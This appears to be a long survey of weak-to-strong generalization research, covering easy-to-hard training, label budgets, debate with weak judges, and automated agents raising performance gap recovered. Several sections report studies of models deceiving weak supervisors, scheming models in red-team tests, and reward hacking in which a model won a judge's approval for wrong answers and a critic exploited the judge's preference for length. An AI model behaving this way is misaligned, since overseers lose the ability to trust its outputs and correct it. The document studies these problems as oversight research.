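| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 81.4 | 81.3 | 80.1 |

The adaptive loss did best in every weak-label comparison in the paper that introduced it. Here it beat naive finetuning in only three of nine tests and beat the fixed loss in two. The fixed loss beat naive finetuning in five. EleutherAI also found mixed results. On BoolQ, with GPT-2 as the supervisor, students trained with either loss were less accurate than the supervisor, which scored 64.9%.

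On ImageNet, OpenAI's original 2023 confidence loss scored 68.3% with a single supervisor. With seven supervisors, a version of Liu and Alahi's method scored 68.6% and RAVEN scored 68.4%, so the newer methods gained at most 0.3 points. RAVEN's advantage was much larger on unfamiliar data, where it averaged 52.0% with three supervisors, compared with 47.2% for the confidence loss.

Improvements from different techniques may also overlap, though within RAVEN they did so only slightly. On unfamiliar images, starting with easy examples improved on a plain average of supervisors by 0.8 points, learning the weights by 1.6, and doing both by 2.2. The overlap was much larger in the selective method. On SciQ with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, adjusting weak labels towards those of similar questions raised PGR by 18 percentage points and the extra training on ARC raised it by about 20, but the complete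 method raised it by only 26. Adding up the gains from separate papers would therefore give a misleading estimate of what a combined method could do.

Another reason for caution is that researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. A new method can then look better than an old one because nobody has tuned the old one for the new task. Guo and colleagues found that results with OpenAI's confidence loss varied considerably with the choice of α, while Lang, Huang and Li ran their tests with the default settings of OpenAI's code. Anthropic addressed this problem in 2026 by re-tuning its baselines.

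## Replacing wrong labels with correct labels on easy problems, 2024 onward

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels every example and gets many wrong. A human overseer could instead label only the cases they can check. The main alternative to OpenAI's setup, called easy-to-hard generalization, is based on this situation. Researchers train the model only on easy examples with correct labels, then test it on hard ones.

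Suppose a reviewer has 80 short programs and 20 long ones, and can reliably judge only the short ones. If the reviewer labels all 100 and gets 12 of the long ones wrong, training favours a student that imitates the reviewer, because a student that reports the truth will match only 88 labels. If the reviewer labels only the short programs, both students can match all 80 labels, so training favours neither.

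Labelling only easy cases creates a covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes between training and testing, but the correct answers for a given input, p(y|x), stay the same. Wrong labels change p(y|x) in the training data, even if the distribution of inputs is the same as in testing.

### The OpenAI team's tests

Burns and colleagues tried three measures of difficulty in an appendix to their paper. For chess, they used puzzle ratings from Lichess, which treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle. They finetuned models on correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. On average, these models did better on the test set than the same models without finetuning. They often improved even on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than without finetuning,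 and sometimes slightly worse.

The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty for the models, because they reflect how hard people find a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first move. Also, a puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model.

The language datasets had no difficulty ratings, so the team rated each question by the smallest model that answered it correctly along with every larger model. The team then trained students on questions up to a given difficulty, with correct labels and the same number of examples each time. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose as the training data included harder questions, so correct labels alone do not solve the problem. Large models often did well even when trained only on easy questions. Small models got worse when the training questions were too hard for them to fit.

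Finally, the team had GPT-4 pick the easier question in each pair, as a rough substitute for human ratings. In preliminary tests, students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions did very well on the hard ones. The team warned that errors in GPT-4's ratings could have made generalization look better than it was, presumably because some hard questions ended up in the easy set.

### School questions and college questions

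Hase and colleagues reported much stronger generalization in January 2024. They used six human measures of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and answer. A seventh measure was the probability that other models assigned to the right answer. In the main experiments, the prompt gave Llama-2-70b, a base model from Meta, eight or ten solved examples before a hard question. Easy examples recovered 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples brought, a share called the supervision gap recovered (SGR). With high-school science and maths questions as examples, the SGR on college questions was 97%.

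Some of these estimates are very uncertain. With 95% confidence intervals, they are 97% ± 59 points for the college questions and 72% ± 93 points for StrategyQA, a set of trivia questions that require combining several facts. The estimate for ARC, the school science questions, is much more certain, at 96% ± 10 points with school grade as the measure of difficulty. Like PGR, SGR becomes unstable when the gap in its denominator is small. Ten examples drawn from all difficulty levels raised accuracy on the combined high-school and college questions from 48% to only 57%.

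The size of the difficulty gap also mattered. On college questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. It is surprising that third-grade science questions help at all. Hase and colleagues used trivially simple examples in the same format to test whether the examples only showed the model the format of the task. Accuracy still varied with the examples' difficulty, so format can't be the whole explanation. They think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, in a way that depends little on difficulty.

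They also compared easy and hard labels under more realistic conditions. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same budget on easy labels gave better results on hard questions more often than not. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the easy labels also gave better results on the high-school and college questions.

### Judging solutions to harder problems

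Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used a model trained on easy problems to grade answers to hard ones. They expected grading to generalize better than solving, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it. Their problems came from MATH, which sorts competition problems into five levels. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The method has three steps:

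1. Finetune a model to write solutions, using easy problems only.
2. Train a reward model on easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution is correct.
3. Have the first model write many solutions to each test problem, and choose the final answer by a vote in which the reward model's scores determine how much each solution counts.

The models were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test set covering all five levels. An unweighted vote over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. The reward model helped more on hard problems than on easy ones, which supports the idea that grading generalizes better than solving.

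The team then used the reward model's scores to train the smaller model further, with DPO or with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. All four models had learned from the same set of solutions to easy problems.

| Further training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| DPO on easy questions | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
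| PPO on easy and hard questions | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO on easy and hard questions | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

The best result, 34.0%, beat the 33.0% of an earlier model that had trained on all five levels. But almost all of the gain came from easy problems. The percentages imply that the test set had about 262 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on those amounts to three more correct answers. DPO on easy problems alone did just as well as PPO on easy and hard problems, so these runs provide little evidence that the reward model's scores on hard problems helped, and the voting results provide better evidence.

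In a test on programming, a reward model trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. Compared with taking a single program, this raised accuracy from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview-level problems and from 0% to 3% on competition problems, by the stricter of two scoring rules.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

An overseer may also be able to pay for some correct labels on hard questions, for example by giving experts more time. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024), both at EleutherAI, studied how to divide a fixed budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, correct ones. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants supported their work and that of Sun, Yu and colleagues.

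Mallen and Belrose set the price of a correct label at $1 and that of a weak label at $0.10, in an imaginary currency. Qwen-1.5 0.5B produced the weak labels. The student, Llama 3 8B, trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. Averaged over five of the original language tasks, the best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

- Up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels, because so few correct ones were affordable.
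- From $256 to $512, a mixture worked best. The weak labels taught the student roughly what the task was, and the correct ones then improved it further.
- From $1,024, it was best to buy only correct labels.

Putting two solved examples in the prompt during finetuning raised accuracy by up to five percentage points at the same cost, even though those examples had weak labels. OpenAI's confidence loss did not help, which matches EleutherAI's earlier results on models of this size.

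Stronger students seemed to need fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 correct labels elicited most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge, but did not reliably do the same for the 8B model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% after finetuning on ten examples, although its earlier training as an assistant may have made the ability unusually easy to elicit. If this trend continues, a few correct labels could be more useful than many weak ones for supervising very capable models.

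That would help only where someone can supply correct labels. In these experiments, the expensive labels were for questions as difficult as those in the test. If no person can judge a task, an overseer could buy correct labels only for easier versions of it, and would again depend on easy-to-hard generalization.

### Finer measures of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, disputed the optimistic results of 2024. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, so that the chance of a correct answer is

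P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one point above that difficulty has a 73% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, finetuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others.

Training helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions. When Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it did well on slightly harder questions but quickly got worse in the harder half. Across the datasets, when training and test questions differed widely in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before finetuning. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

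Part of the disagreement comes from how difficulty was measured. Human ratings had little or no correlation with model-based ones on most datasets, so training on questions that people find easy may include many that models find hard. Human difficulty is still the more relevant measure for oversight, because it determines which labels people can provide. The models also differed. Kordi and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, which may have left less for finetuning to elicit than in the base model that Hase and colleagues used.

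### Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

Many recent models learn to reason by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes out a solution, a program checks the final answer, and training reinforces the solutions whose answers are correct. Results from 2025 and 2026 partly confirm the 2024 findings. Training on easy problems often helps with somewhat harder ones, but it helps much less with the hardest.

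Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the two lowest levels of several kinds of maths and logic problem. Accuracy on logic puzzles harder than those in training rose by 53 percentage points, from about 30%. Accuracy on harder geometry problems rose by only 8 points. On problems about greatest common divisors, accuracy rose from 6% to 10% at level 3 but stayed at 3% at level 5. Even training on levels 1 to 4 did not raise accuracy at level 5.

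The training method can matter as much as the data. *Wan-R1* (2026) compares two ways of training a video model to solve easy mazes. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 97.0% on easy mazes and 57.2% on hard ones, while the model trained with supervised finetuning scored 40.1% and 6.0%. The finetuned model had not mastered even the easy mazes, so the gap on hard mazes doesn't purely reflect a difference in generalization.

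*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to include easy problems in training. A model trained only on problems it can almost never solve gets too little reward to learn from. In the paper's experiments, training on mixtures that included simple problems led to good results on harder ones, even when the hardest level was left out, but training only on very simple problems failed.

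Other results favour hard training problems. Kordi and colleagues report that *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, a 2025 paper by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, found that training on the hardest examples worked best. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training on easy problems reduced the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts, while training on hard ones increased it. But these hard problems came with correct answers, which an overseer would not have.

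An overseer who checked only final answers would also miss poor reasoning that led to a correct one. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems on which models sometimes reached the right answer through flawed steps, and kept doing so throughout training. Training only on easier problems did not improve the models' reasoning on these problems.

### Which version is closer to human oversight

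The easy-only version suits overseers who know the limits of their judgement. A mathematician can mark school problems with near certainty and decline to mark a proof they cannot follow. People already have large collections of problems with known answers, so an overseer who can leave the rest unlabelled has no reason to train a model on guesses.

The original version fits overseers who are wrong without realising it. For example, a reviewer may approve a program with a hidden back door because its summary is reassuring, and think it was an easy case. In the sandwiching study by Bowman and colleagues, almost one label in five would have been wrong even if participants had labelled only the exam questions they were certain about. RLHF can add to such mistakes by making wrong answers more convincing.

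Some tasks may also lack a suitable easy version. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses open-ended research tasks that people find hard to supervise. An agent could train on a related task that people can judge, but someone would still have to check whether it had generalized to the hard one. Methods that help the overseer, such as debate, might make this possible, but according to the paper, it is unclear whether they work for such tasks.

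*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with accurate rewards on easy problems to training with less reliable rewards on hard ones, where "easy" means that a program can easily check the answer. When a program checked the answers, training on easy-to-check problems gave a score of 39.6, compared with 35.7 for hard-to-check problems, where the program made more mistakes. Using a language model to judge the hard-to-check answers, without showing it the correct ones, raised the score to 43.4. Imperfect supervision on harder problems can therefore be better than accurate supervision on easier ones if the judge is good enough. The judge here was a strong model, so the result does not show that a weak overseer's judgements would be equally useful.

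For mathematics, the easy-only version seems closer to what people will face, because they can often tell when they cannot check an answer. The original version seems closer for judging whether code is safe or an assistant is honest, because a convincing wrong answer can look easy to judge. A more realistic experiment would let human labellers skip any question and leave their mistakes on the rest uncorrected. The OpenAI team tried something similar when it filtered weak labels by confidence, but people's confidence may be much less reliable than that of the small models.

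## Objections from alignment researchers, and the proposal to combine approaches

Several objections to weak-to-strong generalization start from the possibility that a student model can do well on every question with a known answer and still be unsafe where nobody can check its work. Some researchers have responded by trying to improve the supervision as well as the student.

### Could the student mislead its supervisor on purpose?

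The students in OpenAI's experiment were base models, which the team assumed had no hidden goals. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), Yang, Shen and colleagues gave students a second goal that conflicted with the first and looked for students that behaved well only where their supervisor could judge them. They call this behavior weak-to-strong deception.

The first goal was harmlessness. Yang and colleagues took 12,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset, each with one reply marked as preferable. A third of the pairs served to train the supervisor, a third to train the student on the supervisor's labels, and a third to test the models. The supervisors were versions of GPT-2, and the students were larger models from the GPT-2 and OPT families. Each student went through three kinds of training:

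- on the supervisor's labels alone
- on those labels, with an extra reward whenever it preferred the harmful reply
- on those labels and 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons about helpfulness, a goal that sometimes conflicts with harmlessness

The second goal causes the student to get some comparisons wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues wanted to know where these new mistakes occur. They say that a model knows a comparison if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right reply a probability of at least 75%. Their deception score is

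DS = (new mistakes on comparisons that the strong model knows and the weak model does not) / (all new mistakes)

If the second goal causes 200 new mistakes and 60 of them are on such comparisons, the score is 30%.

For reward models, the scores were all around 20% or higher, and some exceeded 50% when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. The scores were higher with stronger students and lower with stronger supervisors. The pattern was the same when the students learned preferences directly, as an assistant would, from labels that gave only the supervisor's preferred reply and not its confidence.

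The word "deception" suggests intent, which this score cannot measure. Even if the new mistakes were scattered at random, some would fall on comparisons that only the strong model can judge correctly, so the score would be above zero. Yang and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the trend. With GPT-2 XL as the supervisor, the score grew faster than the share of such comparisons as students became stronger. They concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive.

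For the version with the extra reward, the loss function suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose the supervisor gives the harmless reply a probability of q, and the student currently gives it a probability p that is below 50%. Training then minimises

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)] − 0.5 log(1 − p)

where the last term is the reward for preferring the harmful reply. This is lowest at p = q/1.5. If q is 90%, the lowest point is at 60%, so training pushes the student past 50%, where the extra reward stops, and on towards 90%. But if q is 60%, the lowest point is at 40%, and the student remains on the harmful side. The dividing line is at q = 75%, which is also the threshold below which Yang and colleagues say that a model does not know the answer.

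The student follows the second goal where the supervisor is unsure, because the weak labels counteract that goal less there. A student that didn't know it had a supervisor would do the same. The test used new comparisons, but the student would probably carry this pattern over to those that resemble its training comparisons.

Yang and colleagues also tried training students only on correct, high-confidence labels, but this did not lower the score. That result fits the simpler explanation too, since removing the uncertain examples leaves nothing to oppose the second goal in areas not covered by the supervisor's knowledge. Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate size did lower the scores, though not to zero.

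The result is still worrying for oversight, because companies train assistants for several goals at once, and mistakes concentrated where the supervisor can't see them are dangerous whatever their cause. But it is weak evidence that students deceive deliberately.

A more direct test would use a student that really is working against its overseers. Ansh Radhakrishnan describes one in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a LessWrong post written with help from Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger. A "red team" produces copies of the untrusted model that try to undermine a training method, and the "blue team" that proposed the method has to show that it still works on those copies.

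Radhakrishnan thought this test might be too harsh on methods that examine a model's activations. To counter such methods, the red team would need to shape the model's internals, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do as freely. Radhakrishnan still found it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, but did not consider this a fatal problem. A commenter on the post was more pessimistic, expecting that some oversight methods could pass such a test but that no weak-to-strong method could.

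### Checking a student without an answer key

At Burns's talk in December 2023, an audience member pointed out that the researchers knew the test accuracy only because they had the answers, and asked how anyone would know, with human labels, that the model was generalizing as the labellers intended. EleutherAI's call for a more reliable validation signal came from the same concern.

Burns agreed that this was "a really important question" without an obvious answer. He suggested measuring how underspecified the task is, and said that trusting a superhuman model would also require understanding when and why the training methods work.

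A simple calculation shows how much such a measurement could tell an overseer. Suppose two students learn from the same labels, disagree on a share d of yes-or-no questions and are both wrong on a share s. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so

average error of the two students = d/2 + s

The overseer can measure how often the students disagree (d) but not how often they make the same mistake (s). If the students disagree on 12% of questions, their average error is at least 6%. If they also make the same mistake on another 20%, their average error is 26%, but the overseer would still measure only the 12% disagreement.

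Training more varied students would help if it made shared mistakes rarer. Li and Cai proved that in some cases no amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell whether weak supervision helped. This suggests that overseers will need at least some correct labels or strong assumptions.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike proposes using many imperfect checks together. Researchers would compare a model's claims with its answers to reworded versions of the same question, its behaviour on smaller parts of the task, the claims of weakly supervised copies of the model, and what they can learn from its activations. A model that passed every check would either be telling the truth or be "an incredibly consistent liar". Each added check makes lying successfully more difficult, and Leike hoped to make it too difficult for even the best models.

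This argument is about lying, but a human simulator would also answer consistently, so rephrasing the question would not expose it. Comparing the model with weakly supervised copies would not expose it either if the copies had learned the same beliefs. Looking inside the model seems more promising.

### A leap of faith, or better labels

Leike himself was uneasy about relying on generalization. He wrote that using it on tasks people can't evaluate means taking a "leap of faith on generalization", and said "personally I am not a fan". Superhuman models should be able to tell when people are taking this leap, which makes it a natural point for a model to turn against them. Scalable oversight is more appealing in this respect because it tries to give people a way to check the work.

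However, oversight will not cover everything. Leike expected to need generalization where evaluating a task is no easier than doing it, where supervision is very scarce, or where a model in use meets situations unlike its training. He thought that either approach could align superhuman models alone if it worked perfectly, but he expected to use both. His post suggests several combinations:

- People compare answers with the help of AI critiques, and researchers use weak-to-strong methods to train a reward model on those comparisons.
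- People judge a set of debates, and a large model learns to extend their judgements to new debates.
- People break a large task into pieces until they can divide it no further, and a weakly supervised reward model judges the pieces.
- Researchers train a model through scalable oversight, then use a weakly supervised reward model only to check the result.

The last of these relies least on generalization. If the reward model gave a low score to something the overseers had approved, they would have a reason to investigate. They would learn less from a high score, because the model might have picked up the same mistakes from human labels.

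Radhakrishnan went further and argued that researchers should treat the two approaches as one research direction. The argument starts from ordinary supervised learning, which depends heavily on the labeller being more capable than the model. As models improve, the labeller loses this advantage and falls further behind with each generation. Scalable oversight tries to restore it by making the overseer stronger than the system, often with the system's help, so that the labels improve. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the overseer weak and changes how the student learns from the labels. Researchers can do both at once because the approaches improve different parts of training.

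It follows that researchers should also test oversight and generalization methods in the same way. If the model isn't scheming, the test is sandwiching, and a weaker language model can replace the human. That weaker model may train on some correct labels, but no other model may train on any. A new oversight method would then have to beat the best generalization method, or a combination of the two kinds, as well as other oversight methods. Burns and colleagues had also said that people could use their setup to compare the two kinds.

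In one of Radhakrishnan's examples, a person compares two answers, asks the model to criticise both, and records a preference and their confidence in it. Researchers then train the reward model on only the confident comparisons, or on all of them with a loss that rewards confident predictions. The critiques improve the labels, and the filtering or the loss helps the student learn despite the remaining errors.

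In 2023, the two approaches were hard to study together. A supervisor has to follow instructions and understand arguments to benefit from oversight, and a GPT-2-level model is far too weak for that. But the models that were capable enough were too close to each other in ability to leave the wide gap that makes generalization interesting. Radhakrishnan therefore accepted that researchers would study the approaches separately for a while, but wanted them unified by the time models became dangerous enough to threaten humanity.

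The post also questions whether people need to rely on students generalizing from easy problems to hard ones. Some fields where people can judge the work may be as difficult as alignment research. Radhakrishnan's example is designing secure cryptography, which people may be better at than alignment only because they have worked on it longer. A model could learn from reliable supervision there and transfer what it learned to alignment. It would then have to generalize between subjects instead of from easy problems to hard ones. Radhakrishnan expected this to be easier, although a scheming model could behave well in cryptography and badly in alignment.

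One commenter suggested letting the student improve its own supervision. A student with several theories of what the supervisor wanted could write new test cases that distinguish between them and are simple enough for the supervisor to label well. For instance, if people might have preferred an answer because of its subtle flattery, the student could ask them about flattery directly and learn to treat that preference as a mistake. This would help with underspecification, but only if the student were trying to find out what people want.

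### An old problem under a new name?

Machine learning researchers had studied unreliable labels for years before OpenAI's paper. In self-training, for example, a model labels new examples and then learns from those labels. In his talk, Burns described the confidence loss as "very similar to self-training", and the paper says the loss resembles a method from 2004. One could reasonably ask whether "weak-to-strong generalization" is just a new name for learning from noisy labels.

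Burns and colleagues concede much of this. They call weak-to-strong learning a special type of weakly supervised learning and expect many methods from related fields to carry over. They say the new element is the size of the gap between supervisor and student, and they are interested in gaps like the one between a third-grade supervisor and a twelfth-grade student.

They also compare their problem with debiasing, which tries to remove systematic errors from training data. Most debiasing methods assume that researchers know the bias, for example that a model does worse on a minority group. But a weak supervisor's bias comes from everything it fails to understand, which the overseer can't list in advance.

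Their own tests with random errors and with a loss function for noisy labels partly support this answer, but the tests covered only a few of the many existing methods.

*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) gives another reason why the older work may not be enough. Researchers have studied noise extensively, but mostly for classification and regression. When a model writes text, the error may be in a single word, a passage or the whole response, and learning to generate text is harder than learning to classify. This is a good argument for studying written answers, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's main experiments, which mostly involved classification.

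The objection is therefore fair about the methods but less fair about the question, because until highly capable pretrained models existed, nobody had needed to know how well one learns from a much less capable supervisor.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

Some groups kept the idea of using a weak model in place of a person but did not finetune a student on its labels. They asked instead whether a stronger model could help it judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, gave judges 128 questions from each of nine tasks, every question with two possible answers. They compared three procedures:

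- In debate, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers, normally for three rounds.
- In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random, and the judge could ask it questions.
- In direct answering, the judge had no help.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Direct answering was a stronger baseline. In reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than when answering directly, though judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

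The advantage mostly disappeared on maths, science and logic questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. Extra rounds of debate did not help.

In a more realistic version, the stronger model argued for the answer it preferred, as an assistant in training would. When it argued alone, as a consultant, judges agreed with it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Training a model on these verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side in a debate, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice but somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

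Kenton and colleagues did no training, so they could not see how rewarding debaters for winning would change their behavior. Their debaters had already been trained with RLHF to be honest, among other things, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. They also used no human judges. Their results mainly concern the quality of the labels, which the original experiment takes as given.

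In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a judge who heard only from the proposer. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The percentages show the share of problems each model solved alone.

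| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

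The differences of 1.4 and −0.2 points could easily be due to chance. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the results, since it was wider for Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B than for the first pair. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges checked much less once a critic took part. Both conditions failed in the same pairs, and there were only five pairs in total, so the study can't show which condition matters more.

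When debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong solutions. This is the more important error to prevent, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so one independent critique may be enough.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, then tested debate in training. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout. A stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved maths problems, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation, except in a separate run that used them as the reward to estimate a ceiling on performance.

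With the judge alone, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of its accuracy. The highest accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with correct answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap, measured from the score of the model trained by the judge alone. OpenAI's formula measures from the judge's own score, which was 66.7% of the problems solved. By that formula, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is about 56% with the judge alone and 76% with debate. Both figures use the best point in each run, which an overseer could not identify without the answers, so debate's stability matters more in practice than its two-point lead.

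In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for careful explanation. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that without such limits, training by debate will usually end with the critic exploiting the judge. They cite concurrent work by Wells and others in which the solver's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

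One of their tests is relevant to the deception objection. When they prompted the model to behave badly, training still raised its accuracy, and by more with debate than without. But prompting produces a shallow kind of misalignment, and a model that is trying to protect a goal of its own may be much harder to change through training.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) described OpenAI's work as automated supervision, in which a less advanced network could keep a more advanced one from producing harmful output. That description fits the weak judges here better than it fits OpenAI's small models, which only labelled training examples.

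### Using oversight to make better weak labels

Two groups combined the approaches directly by having the strong model help its supervisor before learning from the supervisor's labels. Sang and colleagues used a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model as the supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter base model as both helper and student. On SciQ's science questions, the helper either wrote background information or debated another copy of itself about whether an answer was correct.

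| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background information | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background information, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Background information improved the supervisor by 7.3 points and the student by 2.2. Debate made both slightly worse. In one example, the supervisor correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the subject of organic chemistry on its own, but accepted it after reading a debate. Sang and colleagues think the helper was bad at following instructions and the debates were too long for such a small supervisor. They also suggest that debate may not suit questions with definite factual answers.

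Better labels did not always produce a better student. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, combining many copies of the smallest supervisor raised supervisor accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the largest student's accuracy stayed at 68.2%. With a stronger supervisor, combining copies raised the largest student's accuracy slightly, from 73.0% to 73.8%.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got better results from debate. Their supervisor had seven billion parameters and their student 14 billion. The main difference was that they trained the supervisor to use debates:

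1. Two copies of the larger model argue for opposite answers to each question, over three turns.
2. The smaller model trains on the questions, the debate transcripts and the correct answers.
3. The researchers repeat this with different debates to get four supervisors, and average their predictions on new questions.
4. The larger model trains on the averaged labels.

| Task | Supervisor | Naive student | Student with debate | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, debate |
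|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44% | 76% |
| BoolQ | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51% | 69% |
| CosmosQA | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30% | 57% |
| Anthropic's preference data | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35% | 70% |

The gains in PGR look large because the gaps between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling are small. On SciQ, 1.1 more points of accuracy added 32 points of PGR. On the preference data, even the ceiling was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so a PGR of 70% there means almost nothing. The other three tasks improved by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

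Much of the benefit also came from combining supervisors. On SciQ, a single supervisor trained with debates raised PGR from 44% to only 50%. Four supervisors trained with the same debates reached 53%, and four trained with different debates reached 76%. The variety in the arguments seems to have mattered more than the use of debate itself.

This combination is vulnerable if the strong model is deceptive, because the model that writes the arguments later learns from the labels they influence. Debate is meant to protect against this, since each copy of the model has an incentive to expose the other's false claims, but that protection depends on whether the weak supervisor can tell which copy is right.

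Lang, Huang and Li excluded GPT-2 models as supervisors because these were too weak to work with a strong model. Their student was only twice the size of its supervisor, while OpenAI's largest student used millions of times as much computing power as its smallest supervisor. Radhakrishnan described the obstacle of weak supervisors in 2023, and better models have only partly removed it. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, still gained nothing from a critic's input.

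## AI agents set to raise performance gap recovered, 2026

Researchers usually try to improve weak-to-strong generalization by thinking of a training method, running it, and checking whether performance gap recovered (PGR) goes up. A program can calculate PGR without anyone reading the answers, so AI agents can carry out the whole process. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper, tried this at Anthropic with three colleagues. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task where human researchers had reached 0.23.

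Most alignment research has no score like performance gap recovered. Leike (2026) wrote on X that the team chose weak-to-strong generalization for this reason, since progress on it would let agents work on "fuzzier alignment problems, where humans can only provide weak supervision". For example, Anthropic suggests using a good weak-to-strong method to improve Claude's ability to plan research projects. That would be a step towards the automated alignment researcher Leike described in 2023.

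### Seven days of tuning and 800 hours of search

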